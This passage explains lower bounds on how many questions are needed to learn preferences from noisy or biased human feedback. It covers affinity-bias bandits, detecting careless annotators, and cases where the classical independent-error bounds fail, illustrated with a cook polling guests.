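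Bias can also depend on the learner's earlier choices. In *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025), a factor f rescales the average feedback on each option according to how often the learner has picked that option. Under some conditions, the regret must be roughly 1/f² times Lai and Robbins's bound, where f is the factor for a rarely chosen option. If that factor is 1/2, the regret must be about four times the bound.

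Finding the careless annotators also takes answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses KL divergence to prove a lower bound on the errors in telling careless annotators from careful ones. Suppose a careful annotator gives the expected answer 75% of the time, and a careless one guesses on half of the questions and so gives it 62.5% of the time. By the bound for a single pair, telling them apart with δ = 0.05 takes at least about 70 test questions. If the careful annotator gives the expected answer only 55% of the time, it takes at least about 2,100, so developers should test annotators on clear cases.

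### When the classical bounds still hold

The bounds for independent errors remain valid as optimistic limits if these complications only make learning harder. This is the case if we can convert independent answers with noise rate ρ, one for one, into the answers people actually give, without knowing the true preference. Any method that works with the actual answers would then also work with independent ones after the conversion, so it can't need fewer questions than the bound.

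Persistent errors meet this condition, because the cook can write down the first answer to each question and reuse it. Extra random errors also meet the condition, as does a bias that replaces some answers with the longer response. For these two, ρ is the noise rate before the extra errors or bias are added. The bound is valid but may be far too low, because the task may be impossible.

The bounds also apply to methods whose guarantee covers more than independent errors at rate ρ, because the guarantee still includes that case. For these methods, the bounds set a minimum number of questions only when the errors really are independent.

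Without one of these conditions, the reply can fail. Suppose a guest makes exactly one mistake in every four answers. The average error rate is 1/4, for which the bound is 4.8 questions at δ = 0.05. But three questions are enough, because at most one of the first three answers is wrong and the majority is therefore always right. If half of the annotators are always right and the others guess, one answer in four is also wrong on average, but a learner who knows which annotators are reliable needs only one answer.

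Small groups are another exception, because the bound assumes that each question goes to a randomly chosen person, who may have been asked before. If 20 guests split 11 to 9 between lasagne and curry, the noise rate is 0.45, and the bound is 132 questions even for a cook who knows the split but not which dish is ahead. But the cook can find the majority's choice with certainty by asking each guest once.
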